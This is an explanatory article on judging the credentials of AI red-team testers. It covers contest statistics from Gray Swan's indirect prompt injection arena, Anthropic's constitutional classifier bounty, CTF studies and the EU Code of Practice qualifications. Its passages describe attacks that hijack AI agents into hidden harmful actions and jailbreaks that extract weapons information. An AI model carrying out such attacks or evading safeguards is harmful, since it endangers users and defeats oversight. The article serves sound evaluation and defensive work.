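Computer security has a public catalogue of known software and hardware flaws, called CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), that handles confirmation rather well. Authorised organisations, often the makers of the affected products, give each flaw an identifier. An entry can credit the people and tools involved, and distinguish the finder from those who reported, coordinated or fixed the flaw.

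If the product's maker issued the entry, a finder's credit in it is strong evidence that the flaw was real and that the credited person found it. The buyer should open the entry, because some are later rejected or disputed, and should check that people use the product. Many entries carry a severity score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), but a serious flaw can be easy to find. Credits are optional, so a missing name means little.

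A prompt injection that makes a particular product leak files can get a CVE entry because there is a product to fix, but a jailbreak that gets a model to discuss nerve agents usually doesn't get one. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, has proposed a CVSS-style scale for jailbreaks, as Ferreira (2026) reported in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*. It would rate how much capability a jailbreak unlocks, how widely it works and how easy it is to use. If companies published these ratings with the finders' names, jailbreak specialists would have a record that outsiders could check. At present they mostly depend on bounty acknowledgements and thanks in company reports.

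### An invented CV

Suppose that a vendor offers a tester called Ines Varga to a company whose AI assistant searches personnel files. Her CV has four relevant lines:

- co-author of a 2025 paper on breaking chatbot safeguards, with a 96% success rate
- five papers on prompt injection since June 2026
- a CVE credit from spring 2026
- "critical jailbreaks reported to two frontier labs"

The 2025 paper has nine authors. According to its list of contributions, Varga built the dataset and ran the scoring, which a co-author confirms by email. The team attacked open models that were already a year old. The paper is some evidence that she is a competent engineer, but almost none that she can break a well-defended system.

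The five recent papers describe one attack tried on five sets of documents, so the buyer counts them as one. An AI model judged whether the attack worked and nobody checked its verdicts, which is a reason to distrust the exact percentages. But Varga wrote the attack herself and published the code, and a group at another university has since used it on a newer model with similar results, which together count for more than the other four papers would have.

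The CVE entry lists Varga as the only finder of a prompt injection flaw in a document assistant. The company that makes the assistant issued the entry, and it thanked her and described the fix in its advisory. This is the best item on her CV because the company confirmed her finding with no interest in flattering her, and the work closely resembles the job.

She can't say more about the jailbreaks because she signed confidentiality agreements. One lab confirms that she sent it a report but won't discuss the contents. The buyer gives her a little credit for the report but none for the word "critical", which the lab hasn't confirmed.

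Varga looks like a good choice for the personnel assistant. But the CV shows none of the domain knowledge that a lab worried about chemical weapons would need, and a strong placing in a public attack competition wouldn't supply it.

### Missing papers and cheap papers

The problem in Varga's last line is common. Some excellent testers have no papers because so much commercial testing is confidential. A buyer who insists on publications will favour academics and people whose employers like publicity. It makes more sense to count a good paper in a tester's favour and to look for other evidence if there isn't one.

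The opposite problem has become much worse. AI tools have made papers easy to write, and many AI researchers post theirs on arXiv, a server for papers not yet peer reviewed. It received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, according to *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026). 闻乐 (2026) reported in the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI that submissions to arXiv's artificial intelligence category grew more than sixfold from 2024 to 2026. Moderators were seeing more thin papers and "salami papers", in which authors split one piece of research into several papers.

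On October 1, 2026, arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month, which Boboris calls a stopgap. Rejected papers count towards the limit, so submitters have a reason to be choosier. But the limit applies to the submitter, not every author, as the blogger telescoper (2026) noted, so co-authors can take turns submitting. Even someone who submits alone can add 24 papers a year to a CV.

Authors who post unchecked AI output, such as references to papers that don't exist, now risk a year's suspension from arXiv, according to CERN Courier (2026). A buyer can look up a few references in minutes, and an invented one is a good reason to stop reading. Real references don't prove that the author did the work, so the buyer could also ask the tester to pick their best paper and spend half an hour on a call discussing the attacks that failed. Papers tend to omit failed attacks, but someone who carried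 them out will remember them.

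## Gray Swan's public attack competitions and what a ranking shows

Contest organisers record failed attacks, which papers tend to leave out. Gray Swan's Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, a three-week public contest, drew 464 participants. They made 271,588 attempts to hijack AI agents and succeeded 8,648 times, about once in every 31 tries. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports both figures and charts how unevenly the participants shared the effort and the successes. That chart is the most useful part of the paper for a buyer assessing a contestant's CV.

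In each of the 41 scenarios, an AI agent did an ordinary job, such as sorting email or fixing a program, and the contestant could write a piece of text that the agent would read. The text had to make the agent take a specified harmful action, such as marking an urgent email as read, without the agent's reply alerting the user. The targets were 13 models from nine companies, and the prizes totaled $40,000. Gray Swan hid the models' names and gave every contestant a different set of code names, so nobody could pick a model known to be weak.

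Contestants could read the agent's reply before deciding whether to submit an attack for judging, and they submitted about a quarter of their attempts. In most scenarios, a program then checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and an AI model judged whether the agent's reply revealed the attack.

The paper is mostly about the models. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, took part. It belongs to NIST, the US standards agency, which describes such contests as a way to assess how secure AI systems are. The ranking of people is a by-product, so a buyer has to work out what it measures.

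### Skill or stamina

A chart by Dziemian and colleagues shows that the top 50 participants, 11% of the field, made about 88% of the successful attacks and about 88% of the attempts. The paper says that "a small number of skilled participants" had a disproportionate influence on the results. But if the same 50 people led both counts, their success rate was 3.2%, the same as everyone else's. They averaged nearly 4,800 attempts and about 150 successes each, while the other participants averaged about 80 attempts and two or three successes.

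Persistence therefore explains the concentration of successes among a few contestants at least as well as skill does. The figures are approximate, and the 50 people with the most attempts may not be the 50 with the most successes. The best contestants may also have spent their time on the hardest models, which would lower the average success rate and hide their skill. Still, a buyer can't infer from a large number of successes that a contestant was unusually likely to succeed on any given attempt.

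Attacks that worked in many scenarios are better evidence of skill. Dziemian and colleagues searched the successful attacks for near-identical texts that had worked in at least three scenarios, and found five groups of them. In each of the four groups that covered the most scenarios, all the attacks came from a single person, different for each group. Nine people contributed to the fifth. The widest group had 63 attacks, which worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

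Each of those four people had found a general technique, which a company would want to know about before an attacker finds it. But reusing a technique inflates a contestant's score, since one technique produced 63 successes. A buyer could ask a high-ranking contestant how many different techniques produced their successes.

An earlier Gray Swan contest was much bigger. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models in March and April 2025. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, a rate of 3.4%, which is close to the rate in the later contest. AI models first judged each attack, and contestants could appeal to experts at the British and American government AI institutes.

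Success was concentrated there too. The top ten contestants, about 0.5% of the field, made 8,955 successful "breaks", or roughly 14% of the total if Gray Swan counted both figures the same way. Gray Swan's (2025) leaderboard lists breaks and prize money but not attempts, so a reader can't tell how much work each contestant put in.

### What earns a high place

In the 2025 contest, Gray Swan ranked people by how many different combinations of model and harmful behaviour they broke. Repeat successes on the same combination did not count towards this ranking, and speed decided ties. The rules in Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge* mention no penalty for failed attempts. Gray Swan also divided $45,000 in proportion to each person's number of breaks, and paid $300 to the first person to break a model on every behaviour released in a given week.

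The top five contestants each had 924 breaks. The contest had 44 behaviours, and 44 times 21 is 924, so they had probably broken everything that counted towards the ranking. If so, only speed separated first place from fifth. The contestant in tenth place had 835 breaks, 90% of the leaders' total. The person in fourth place won the most money of the ten, $9,262 compared with $7,332 for first place, so two people could truthfully claim on a CV to have come top.

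A high place under these rules is good evidence of breadth, persistence and speed, but weaker evidence that the attacks were difficult or reliable. Some organisers give more weight to difficulty or reliability. Microsoft awards more points for harder levels in its prompt injection contest. The GSMA, the mobile operators' trade body, uses the success rate to help break ties in its *Gen AI Red Team Challenge*.

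In another of its contests, Gray Swan required an attack to work in every one of several test cases. About 7% of submissions passed, compared with 13% in the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, though the tasks differed. A buyer should prefer a placing under the stricter rule. Dziemian and colleagues judged each attack only once, and many successful attacks failed when they ran them again on the same model.

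Contestants in the arena also did only part of a paid tester's job. They could see the agent's whole conversation up to the point of attack, knew exactly what harmful action they had to cause, and didn't have to write a report. A paid tester has to find out how the system works and decide which failures would matter to the client.

### Two invented contestants

Suppose Marek succeeds on 160 of 5,000 attempts (3.2%) and Joy succeeds on 50 of 500 (10%). A leaderboard that counts successes would put Marek far ahead, even though Joy's success rate is about three times as high. The difference in rates can't plausibly be luck, because someone with Marek's rate would average about 16 successes in 500 attempts and would almost never get 50.

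A buyer who pays by the day might now prefer Joy, but the choice also depends on which models the two attacked. In the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, contestants succeeded on 0.5% of their attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% of those against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The table is based on the assumption that Marek attacked only Claude Opus 4.5 during the contest and Joy attacked only Gemini 2.5 Pro.

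| | Model attacked | Attempts | Successes | Successes at the average rate for that model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marek | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5,000 | 160 | 25 |
| Joy | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 500 | 50 | 43 |

Marek now looks exceptional and Joy slightly above average. But under the 2025 scoring rule, Marek could have earned at most 44 points, one for each behaviour on the single model, and would have finished far from the top. Besides a contestant's rank, the buyer needs to know how many attempts they made and which models they attacked. The contestant may be able to supply the attempt count and model list from their account history.

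Attacks that break well-defended models also tend to work better on other models. Dziemian and colleagues took a selection of successful attacks and tried them on the other models. The 44 that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the others. None of the attacks taken from Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. A contestant who has broken the strongest model can probably break the rest, but breaking a weak model is little evidence that a contestant can break the strongest.

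### One high placing and several

Luck affects every contest result. A contestant may happen to start with a promising idea, or an attack that usually fails may work when it counts.

Placing high in two contests is stronger evidence of skill than placing high in one. Suppose 4,000 people enter a contest and 400 of them are strong. If each strong contestant has a one in four chance of reaching the top 200 and each ordinary contestant has a one in 36 chance, the top 200 will include about 100 of each. If everyone enters a second contest with the same chances, about 25 of those 100 strong contestants will reach the top 200 again, along with about three of the ordinary ones. The share of strong contestants therefore rises from about half of those who placed in the first contest to about 90% of those who placed in both.

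Most of the first top 200 do worse in the second contest, although none of them has lost any skill. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. People chosen for an extreme result were, on average, lucky as well as good, and the luck doesn't carry over. A buyer who hires someone because of one spectacular result should expect their next result to be weaker.

Gray Swan has run contests since 2024, and the first had 631 participants (Gray Swan, 2024). A buyer can look for the same name in several of them. Repeated success helps rule out luck, but it is much less useful for ruling out free time as the explanation, because free time also carries over from one contest to the next. Someone who has time to make 5,000 attempts in every contest will keep placing well.

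Some rankings openly reward sustained participation. Gray Swan's *Proving Ground*, a weekly contest, gives ten points for each successful break, recognises unbroken runs of participation and adds the results to a public profile. Gray Swan tells contestants that this kind of "verified track record" gets people hired. But contestants earn a skill label for each behaviour they attempt, even if they fail, so a buyer should look at their successful breaks rather than their labels.

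Employers who have seen a contestant's failed attempts can better judge that person's skill. Gray Swan promised the top ten in the 2025 contest fast-tracked job interviews with itself and the UK's AI Security Institute. One of the five people who tied for first place now works at Gray Swan as a red-team engineer, according to Croft, in *Agent Red-Teaming*. Since Gray Swan could check every attempt that person had made, its decision to hire them is probably better evidence of skill for another buyer than the difference between first place and fifth.

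### Whether declared experience predicts results

Buyers who don't trust rankings may ask testers how much experience they have. There is little evidence that their answers predict performance, and the oldest evidence comes from a model that was much easier to attack than today's. In *Don't Listen To Me*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) asked 92 people to get GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, to write a believable fake news story. Half had rated their knowledge of jailbreaking at 5 or below on a ten-point scale, and the rest at 6 or above.

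The self-declared experts tended to get more detailed answers and to succeed more often. Some novices failed at every attempt, but many succeeded. Yu and colleagues tested only whether help from ChatGPT made a statistically significant difference, and it didn't. They didn't test the gap between experts and novices, so it is unclear how much of it was due to chance.

Asking directly for the fake story never worked, but 39 of the 46 novices tried it, compared with 11 of the 46 experts. So part of the experts' advantage was knowing to skip approaches that don't work, and a novice could learn that in an afternoon.

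Anthropic gave experienced people a much harder task, inviting outsiders to attack a prototype of its "constitutional classifiers", filters that monitor a model's inputs and outputs. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 800 people applied and Anthropic invited 405. Applicants described themselves as newcomers, part-timers or hobbyists, or full-time security bounty hunters. Most of those invited had jailbroken models before, and some hunted bounties full-time. Claude 3 Opus, an AI model, had scored nearly all of them for effort, skill and ethics based on their written answers.

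About 183 of the 405 took an active part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that would extract answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but nobody found one. The most successful participant, across all of their reports, got fully detailed answers to only six of the ten questions. However, the prototype was unusually strict and would have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic.

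Sharma and colleagues don't compare newcomers' results with those of full-time bounty hunters, so we can't tell from the test whether declared experience helped. The test does show that a mostly experienced group can fail against a strong enough defence, and a buyer shouldn't hold such a failure against its members.

Anthropic paid participants in the programme $95,000 in all for answers with at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give. Sharma and colleagues found that the highest-scoring reports mostly exploited weaknesses in the grading, for instance by getting very long answers that happened to contain the right terms. Exploiting the rules this way is a real skill in an attacker, but a buyer should ask what the model gave away before treating a bounty payment as proof of a dangerous jailbreak.

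The Decoder reported that Anthropic then ran a public round from February 3 to 10, 2025. According to an unofficial summary also called *Constitutional Classifiers*, 339 active participants had more than 300,000 interactions with the system. It withstood attacks for five days, but four people eventually passed all eight levels. Anthropic judged that one had found a true universal jailbreak.

A place among those four, about 1% of the participants, is a very strong sign of expertise because so many people tried the same thing and failed. The public round was hard enough to separate a few people from everyone else, whereas the 2025 agent contest was so easy that only speed separated its best five. A test can also be too hard to be informative. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reported in January 2026 that, in more than 1,700 hours of attacks on a successor system, no attack got answers to all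 eight target questions in as much detail as an undefended model would give.

### Experience in hacking contests

*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) followed 41 players through a 24-hour capture-the-flag contest (CTF) on a university campus. In a CTF, players solve hacking puzzles to find hidden strings called flags. Eight of the ten highest scorers had attended two or fewer CTFs before, and four of those eight had attended none.

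Tang and colleagues' study is weak evidence that experience doesn't matter, because few of the players had much of it. Of the 41 players, 17 had never attended a CTF and another 19 had attended one to four. A random draw of ten players would therefore be expected to include about nine who had attended four or fewer. Most players were also undergraduates, so the study provides almost no evidence about people with ten years in the trade.

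The players' ratings of their own knowledge were more informative. Nearly all the high scorers with little contest experience rated their knowledge of the relevant subjects, such as cryptography, as at least intermediate, while fewer than half of all players did. One of these high scorers had attended a single CTF but had the highest self-rated knowledge on a three-person team, and earned 60% of its points. Experience with AI also seemed to help. Among players who reported little knowledge of CTF subjects but a lot of practice using AI for security puzzles, 64% had intermediate or high scores. Among those who reported neither knowledge nor practice, 85% solved one puzzle or none.

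The groups were small, and Tang and colleagues had to divide team scores between individuals, so these percentages could easily change in a larger study. The players also had no reason to exaggerate to the researchers, but a tester bidding for a contract does. A sensible buyer would ask what a tester knows, test those claims, and give less weight to how many contests the tester has entered.

### AI agents in the same contests

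Tang and colleagues also gave the puzzles to AI agents that worked without human help. The best agent scored 4,900 of the 7,700 available points, which would have put it second among the human teams. It ran for about four hours and cost less than $100 in model fees. Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, would have come third.

AI agents were already doing well in CTFs in 2025. In *Cybersecurity AI*, Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues (2025) report that an agent developed by their employer, Alias Robotics, captured 41 of 45 flags at Neurogrid, a Hack The Box contest, and won the $50,000 first prize. They call puzzle-style CTFs a "solved game".

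Neurogrid alone doesn't prove that, because all 155 teams were AI teams. The agent's results against people were good but more mixed. In a contest on industrial systems with more than 1,200 teams, it led after seven hours and finished sixth after its developers paused it halfway through. In a contest with 8,129 teams, it was 22nd when they stopped it after three hours, and it finished 859th. Because of the pauses, the final positions are hard to interpret and the early ones are evidence only of speed.

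By 2026, the case no longer depended on a developer's account of its own product. In December 2025, Gray Swan announced in its *Latest News* a study with Stanford in which AI agents outperformed most of the human professionals at penetration testing, which is closer to paid work than puzzles are. Tang and colleagues then found that a campus contest had the same problem as the big online ones. Their best agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Anthropic has released much stronger models since, so a contestant's software could probably do better today than the agents did in that contest.

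Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues recommend contests in which teams defend their own systems while attacking others', because they think these test abilities that remain human "for now". Such contests may be harder to automate, but the recommendation dates from 2025, and a year later a buyer can't be sure that an attack-and-defence result came from unaided people.

Automation can also affect contests to attack AI models, as Nasr and colleagues' automated search showed. Gray Swan's rules on AI help have varied. Its 2025 agent contest banned automation tools and required people to write their attacks by hand, and the general rules on its arena site also forbid using automated tools to generate jailbreaks. The Proving Ground, however, allows people to use AI to help write attacks, as long as they send each message themselves.

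### What an online record now proves

An online ranking proves that someone using the account, perhaps with a lot of software, got a certain result. Ten years ago, a buyer could reasonably assume that this was one person working alone. Organisers can forbid AI help, but they probably could not detect an attack that a contestant had copied from a chatbot.

As with OffSec's AI red-teaming exam, a buyer can't tell from the result how much the person contributed, which may be very little. Tang and colleagues recorded 2,299 chat messages between players and an AI assistant, and found that players typically ran the commands it suggested and sent back the output within 23 seconds. They rejected fewer than 1% of its suggestions after reviewing them. An expert who read some of the logs thought players were often just passing messages between the AI and the computer. A client who hired such a player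 could get similar work by paying for the AI directly.

Buyers can't learn much about contestants' expertise from a contest's entry requirements. CrowdStrike's *Agents of Chaos* (August 2026) announced an online AI red-teaming contest with $100,000 in prizes and said "anyone who can type" could play. Big prizes may attract strong contestants, but they also give people more reason to use hidden help.

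Buyers can first check that the candidate owns the account, because contestants often compete under pseudonyms, such as "Bob1", one of the five leaders in 2025. The candidate can log in during a video call and show the account's history, or ask the organiser to confirm their identity by email. The history may show how many attempts they made and over what period. Gray Swan allows only one registration per person but can't see who is typing, so if the history shows thousands of messages sent at all hours, the buyer could ask whether anyone else used the account.

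A supervised, on-site event is better evidence because the organiser can see who is at the keyboard. But the players in Tang and colleagues' study were on site and still used AI throughout. To learn what the person contributed, a buyer needs either results from a contest where the organiser controlled the software on the machines or a log of what the contestant asked the AI to do.

Few public contests offer that, so the buyer may have to arrange it. One way is to watch the candidate attack an unfamiliar system for two hours, the first without AI and the second with whatever tools they like. Before each attempt, the candidate says what they expect to happen and why. Someone who understands the attacks will often be wrong, but when an attempt fails they will have a reason for what they try next. Someone who has only been relaying an AI's messages will struggle in the first hour.

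## The EU Code of Practice and its list of tester qualifications

Watching every candidate at work takes time, and a company that answers to a regulator also needs written criteria. The European Union has a code of practice for developers of advanced AI models, which independent experts published in July 2025. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues include a short list of qualifications for people who test these models in an appendix to their *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*.

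### Who has to follow the Code

The chapter applies only to models with "systemic risk", the EU's term for the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. It specifies four such risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; large-scale cyberattacks; loss of human control over a model; and manipulation of large populations or powerful people. Developers of these models have legal duties under the EU's AI Act, and following the Code is one way to meet them.

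Signing the Code is voluntary. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta isn't on the list. A developer that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act and show its compliance in some other way. Samwald and colleagues warn that even following the Code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance.

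The Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce these duties on August 2, 2026. It can demand information or access to a model, fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, and have a model withdrawn from the market. But the Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls talks with developers the "first tool of choice". The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, with extra questions for developers of systemic-risk models, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI companies. The office's evaluation unit had 36 staff in late July, as Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, so it probably can't check many individual testers' backgrounds.

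The Code doesn't bind testers or a bank that wants its chatbot tested. The bank can still use the Code's list of tester qualifications, and any vendor that works for frontier labs should be able to say how well its testers meet them.

### What the appendices require

Appendix 3.4 covers the teams that evaluate a model, whether by red teaming or by other methods such as question sets and uplift studies (experiments comparing how well people do a task with and without a model). Each team must "combine technical expertise with relevant domain knowledge". As signs of one or both, Samwald and colleagues list:

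- a PhD, recognised and peer-reviewed publications, or equivalent research or engineering experience, relevant to the risk
- having designed or developed a method of evaluating models for that risk, which must be published and either peer-reviewed or widely used
- three years' work in a field directly relevant to the risk or, if the field is new, equivalent experience from study or from a field with directly transferable knowledge

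These qualifications are "indicative", so a developer can accept other evidence. They also don't separate technical expertise from domain expertise. Five virologists could each meet the first line even if none of them could get around a model's refusal. The team would fail the requirement to combine both kinds of expertise, but a compliance officer checking each person's qualifications might never notice.

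The list doesn't include skill at attacking models, although other parts of the Code depend on it. Developers must test their safeguards against jailbreaking, and their evaluators must be at least as good at drawing out a model's abilities as the people likely to misuse it. A buyer who uses the list should therefore add a requirement for attack skill, such as a recent, checkable record of breaking well-defended models.

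The same appendix also covers working conditions, which buyers tend to neglect. Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations. Where appropriate, the team should also get the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, so that a chemist with no attack skill can test the model's knowledge. The team still needs a skilled attacker to establish whether an outsider could get the same answers from the public version.

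Appendix 3.5 requires developers to use independent outside evaluators as well as their own staff. These evaluators need significant expertise in the risk and must be "technically skilled and experienced in conducting model evaluations". They also need proper information security and an agreement to protect any trade secrets they will see. The requirements are stricter than those for individual team members because domain expertise and evaluation experience are both compulsory, but the appendix gives no examples of what would prove either. Developers may take an outside firm's word that it has enough staff.

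A developer can skip outside evaluation if the model is similar to, or safer than, one it has already assessed, or if the developer looked early for qualified evaluators and failed to appoint any. The Code gives a public call open for 20 business days as an example of a sufficient search.

A developer could abuse that exemption by advertising for four weeks with poor pay and a sweeping confidentiality agreement, then releasing the model without outside tests if nobody suitable accepts. It would have to justify the exemption to the AI Office and count the missing tests as extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. But the appendix sets no minimum pay for the work, so preventing abuse depends largely on how sceptical the AI Office is. The exemption is legitimate in some fields, such as nuclear weapons, where hardly anyone outside government is qualified.

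Developers that appoint outside testers must use the qualification criteria to explain their choice to the AI Office. Other buyers are unlikely to see that explanation, because developers publish only summaries of their reports, and only where safety requires it. However, signatories must publish the criteria they use to select outside evaluators to study a model after its release, and anyone can copy those criteria.

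### Four invented applicants

Suppose four people apply to test whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon or attack a hospital's computers.

The virologist has a PhD and ten years in the laboratory, but has never attacked a model. On paper, they are an excellent candidate for the biology work and meet two of the three lines. They can write realistic requests and spot a wrong temperature in the reply. But they are a weak attacker. If the model refuses, they may only reword the request politely a few times and then report that the model is safe.

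The penetration tester has an OSCP certificate and four years at a security consultancy. The four years meet the list's requirement for cyber risk. The certificate isn't on the list, so at best it supports a claim to "equivalent" engineering experience. Neither is relevant to biological risk, so the penetration tester could join a team for the biology test only to supply technical skills.

The competition winner has no degree, no papers and no published method, but has two years of contest results, including several successful attacks on the strongest model available, and may well be the best attacker of the four. They can qualify only under the words "equivalent experience". It is reasonable to argue that contest results count, because attacking language models is a new field and Gray Swan held its first contest only in September 2024. But the developer has to make that argument and defend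 it to a regulator. A cautious legal department will be tempted to hire someone with a doctorate instead, because it would not have to justify that person's qualifications.

The labelling contractor has spent three years rating chatbot answers for a data company. For the first two years, the answers were about recipes, contracts and homework. The third year was on a project with "CBRN safety" in its name (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). Read properly, the Code excludes this person, since rating recipes is not work in "a field directly relevant to the systemic risk". A developer short of staff could still write "three years in AI safety evaluation" on the form. The three-year criterion ignores results, so a contractor whose ratings nobody ever checked looks the same as one whose ratings were excellent. On paper, the contractor may even look better qualified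 than the competition winner.

The list works better for teams. Neither the virologist nor the competition winner could do the biology test alone, but together they could, with the virologist writing the requests and grading the replies while the winner gets past the refusals. A buyer who insisted on both abilities in one person would also have very few candidates. Suppose that, of 1,000 applicants, 100 are good attackers and 100 know virology. If the two abilities are unrelated, only about ten people will have both, whereas a buyer who hires a pair can choose each member from a hundred.

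Pairing an attacker with a virologist can fail if they work in sequence, because the attacker may throw away a vague reply that the virologist would have recognised as the missing step. They need to sit together, or the virologist should at least read some of the failed attempts. A vendor can also use a team to hide its weak members, by naming two professors in the proposal and leaving the attacks to whoever is free. The buyer should ask the vendor to name who will write the requests, who will carry out the attacks and who will grade the results.

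### Checking degrees, laboratory work and licences

Most of the qualifications on the list are fairly easy to check, but the records are in different places for different subjects.

| Domain | Degree | Practical record | Licence or professional title | Security clearance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | University or national checking service | Papers; former laboratory head | Medical or veterinary register, for clinicians | Seldom needed, except for biodefence work |
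| Chemistry | University or national checking service | Papers and patents; former employer | Royal Society of Chemistry, for Chartered Chemists | Seldom needed, except for defence work |
| Nuclear | University or national checking service | Former employer, which may confirm only dates and job title | Nuclear regulator, for reactor operators | Sponsoring agency, usually through an employer that holds clearance itself |
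| Cyber | University, though many good testers have no degree | Credits for reported flaws; certificate issuers; past clients | UK Cyber Security Council, for chartered professionals | Sponsoring agency, usually through an employer that holds clearance itself |

Many American universities confirm degrees through the National Student Clearinghouse, and British ones through a service called HEDD. The buyer will generally need the candidate's consent, and a refusal is good reason to doubt the claimed degree.

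Laboratory experience is harder to check and often matters more. Someone can earn a doctorate in virology by analysing gene sequences on a computer, without ever growing a virus. That person might be very good at judging a model's account of how a virus evolves, but miss a practical mistake in its laboratory instructions. A buyer who needs instructions graded should ask which techniques the candidate has used personally, then confirm the answer with the head of the laboratory. Papers help less, because a long list of authors rarely shows who did the laboratory work.

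Licences are easy to look up but tend not to show the expertise a buyer needs. A doctor's or reactor operator's licence doesn't show that the holder could recognise a workable weapon. American scientists who handle the most dangerous pathogens need individual approval from the federal government, including a background check. That approval is better evidence of relevant work, but there is no public list of approved people, so the buyer has to ask the scientist's institution.

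### Why nuclear testing needs government staff

For nuclear weapons, even a perfect set of references may not be enough, because the correct answers are secret. US law treats information about weapon design as classified unless the government has released it. A professor of nuclear engineering who has never worked on weapons can check a model's textbook physics, but not details that textbooks leave out. A former weapons designer could check those details but would break the law by telling an ordinary buyer the result, since even confirming that a detail is correct reveals secret information.

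Anthropic dealt with this by going to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US Department of Energy agency responsible for the country's nuclear weapons. *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* (2025) reports that the NNSA had been assessing Anthropic's models for nuclear risk since 2024. Anthropic, the NNSA and the department's national laboratories then built a filter that separates worrying conversations about nuclear topics from harmless ones. It was right 96% of the time in preliminary tests. Because the builders tested their own filter, the figure is weak evidence of how it would cope with a determined attacker. Still, the partnership makes sense because it combined government experts' knowledge of what to look for with Anthropic's ability to build the filter.

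Few other buyers can expect that kind of help. Samwald and colleagues include "proxy evaluations for classified materials" among the methods a developer may use. These give the model an unclassified task that requires similar knowledge to the classified one, so a tester without clearance can mark the answers. The test's value depends on how closely the two tasks resemble each other, which only someone with clearance can judge.

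A vendor may advertise "cleared nuclear experts". A clearance shows that a government was willing to trust a person with secrets, not what that person knows. Guards and administrators at weapons laboratories hold clearances too. A clearance also doesn't entitle anyone to discuss classified material with a private client, so unless a government agency is involved in the test, a buyer should assume that the vendor is offering a proxy test and pay accordingly.

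### Other written criteria

OWASP's vendor guide is for a much wider range of buyers than the EU Code, but it covers a vendor's methods more than its people. Buyers can fill this gap when they follow its advice on novel findings and human checks, by asking the vendor who found a new flaw and who verified a serious one. They can then check those people's backgrounds as they would check any other CV.

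The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of organisations that test AI models, has a standard called AEF-1, *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. Its rules on conflicts of interest have drawn heavy criticism. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that the employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. Bak-Coleman also objects that the standard requires evaluators to disclose ownership by a competitor but does not expressly prevent a competitor from controlling them.

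To illustrate the problem, Bak-Coleman describes a brother and sister who found an AI company with their father's money. The brother gives his shares to his sister, leaves, and sets up an evaluation organisation that their father's charity funds. While he is evaluating the company's model, she offers him a job at four times his salary.

The example is far-fetched, but the job offer is plausible because testers and AI companies recruit from the same small group of people. A tester who hopes to work for a lab has a reason to go easy on it. But very strict rules, such as a ban on anyone with recent ties to a lab, would exclude some of the best attackers in the field. The team that broke 12 published defences in *The Attacker Moves Second* included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

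For a buyer, independence and competence are separate questions. If SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models for biological risk, says it follows AEF-1, a client learns something about its relationship with the developer. The client still has to ask whether SecureBio's testers can culture a virus or bypass a model's safeguards.

The AI Evaluator Forum has also published an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which has more than 100 signatories. It covers "embedded" evaluators, outsiders who work inside an AI company with access similar to an employee's. Its independence conditions rule out ownership by a frontier AI company, other significant business with one, and payment that depends on the findings. A firm that also sells a lab large amounts of training data would fail the second condition. The letter's competence condition is "deep relevant technical expertise"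 in each organisation, which every vendor will claim to have.

A developer's own safety policy may not reveal much either. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, released a safety policy template that is based on the EU Code and has a section on qualified evaluation teams. Anyone may copy the template, which helps small developers but means that a policy's description of qualified teams may have been copied from it.

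Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first US state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits start in 2028, so a vendor that already calls itself "SB 315 qualified" is referring to a market that doesn't exist yet. Until the audits begin, nobody can see whom developers hire as auditors or whether the state rejects any. And an auditor who is good at checking that a company followed its own procedures may not know how to attack a model.

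### Should someone accredit testers?

Every buyer now has to repeat the same checks. Accreditation would let one body do them once and publish the result. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body that would both accredit and fund evaluators. Government institutes also test models, so the paper slightly overstates its case when it says that AI safety claims still rest entirely on tests that companies run themselves or buy from vendors they have chosen. But a tester who depends on the developer for the next contract has an incentive to please it, and accreditation without separate funding would leave that incentive in place.

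Demand for testers may soon exceed the supply of good ones. California and dozens of countries want compulsory AI audits while lawmakers are still learning what evaluators do, according to News From The States' *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). If thousands of companies suddenly need an audit, many people will start calling themselves auditors, and buyers will have trouble telling which ones are qualified.

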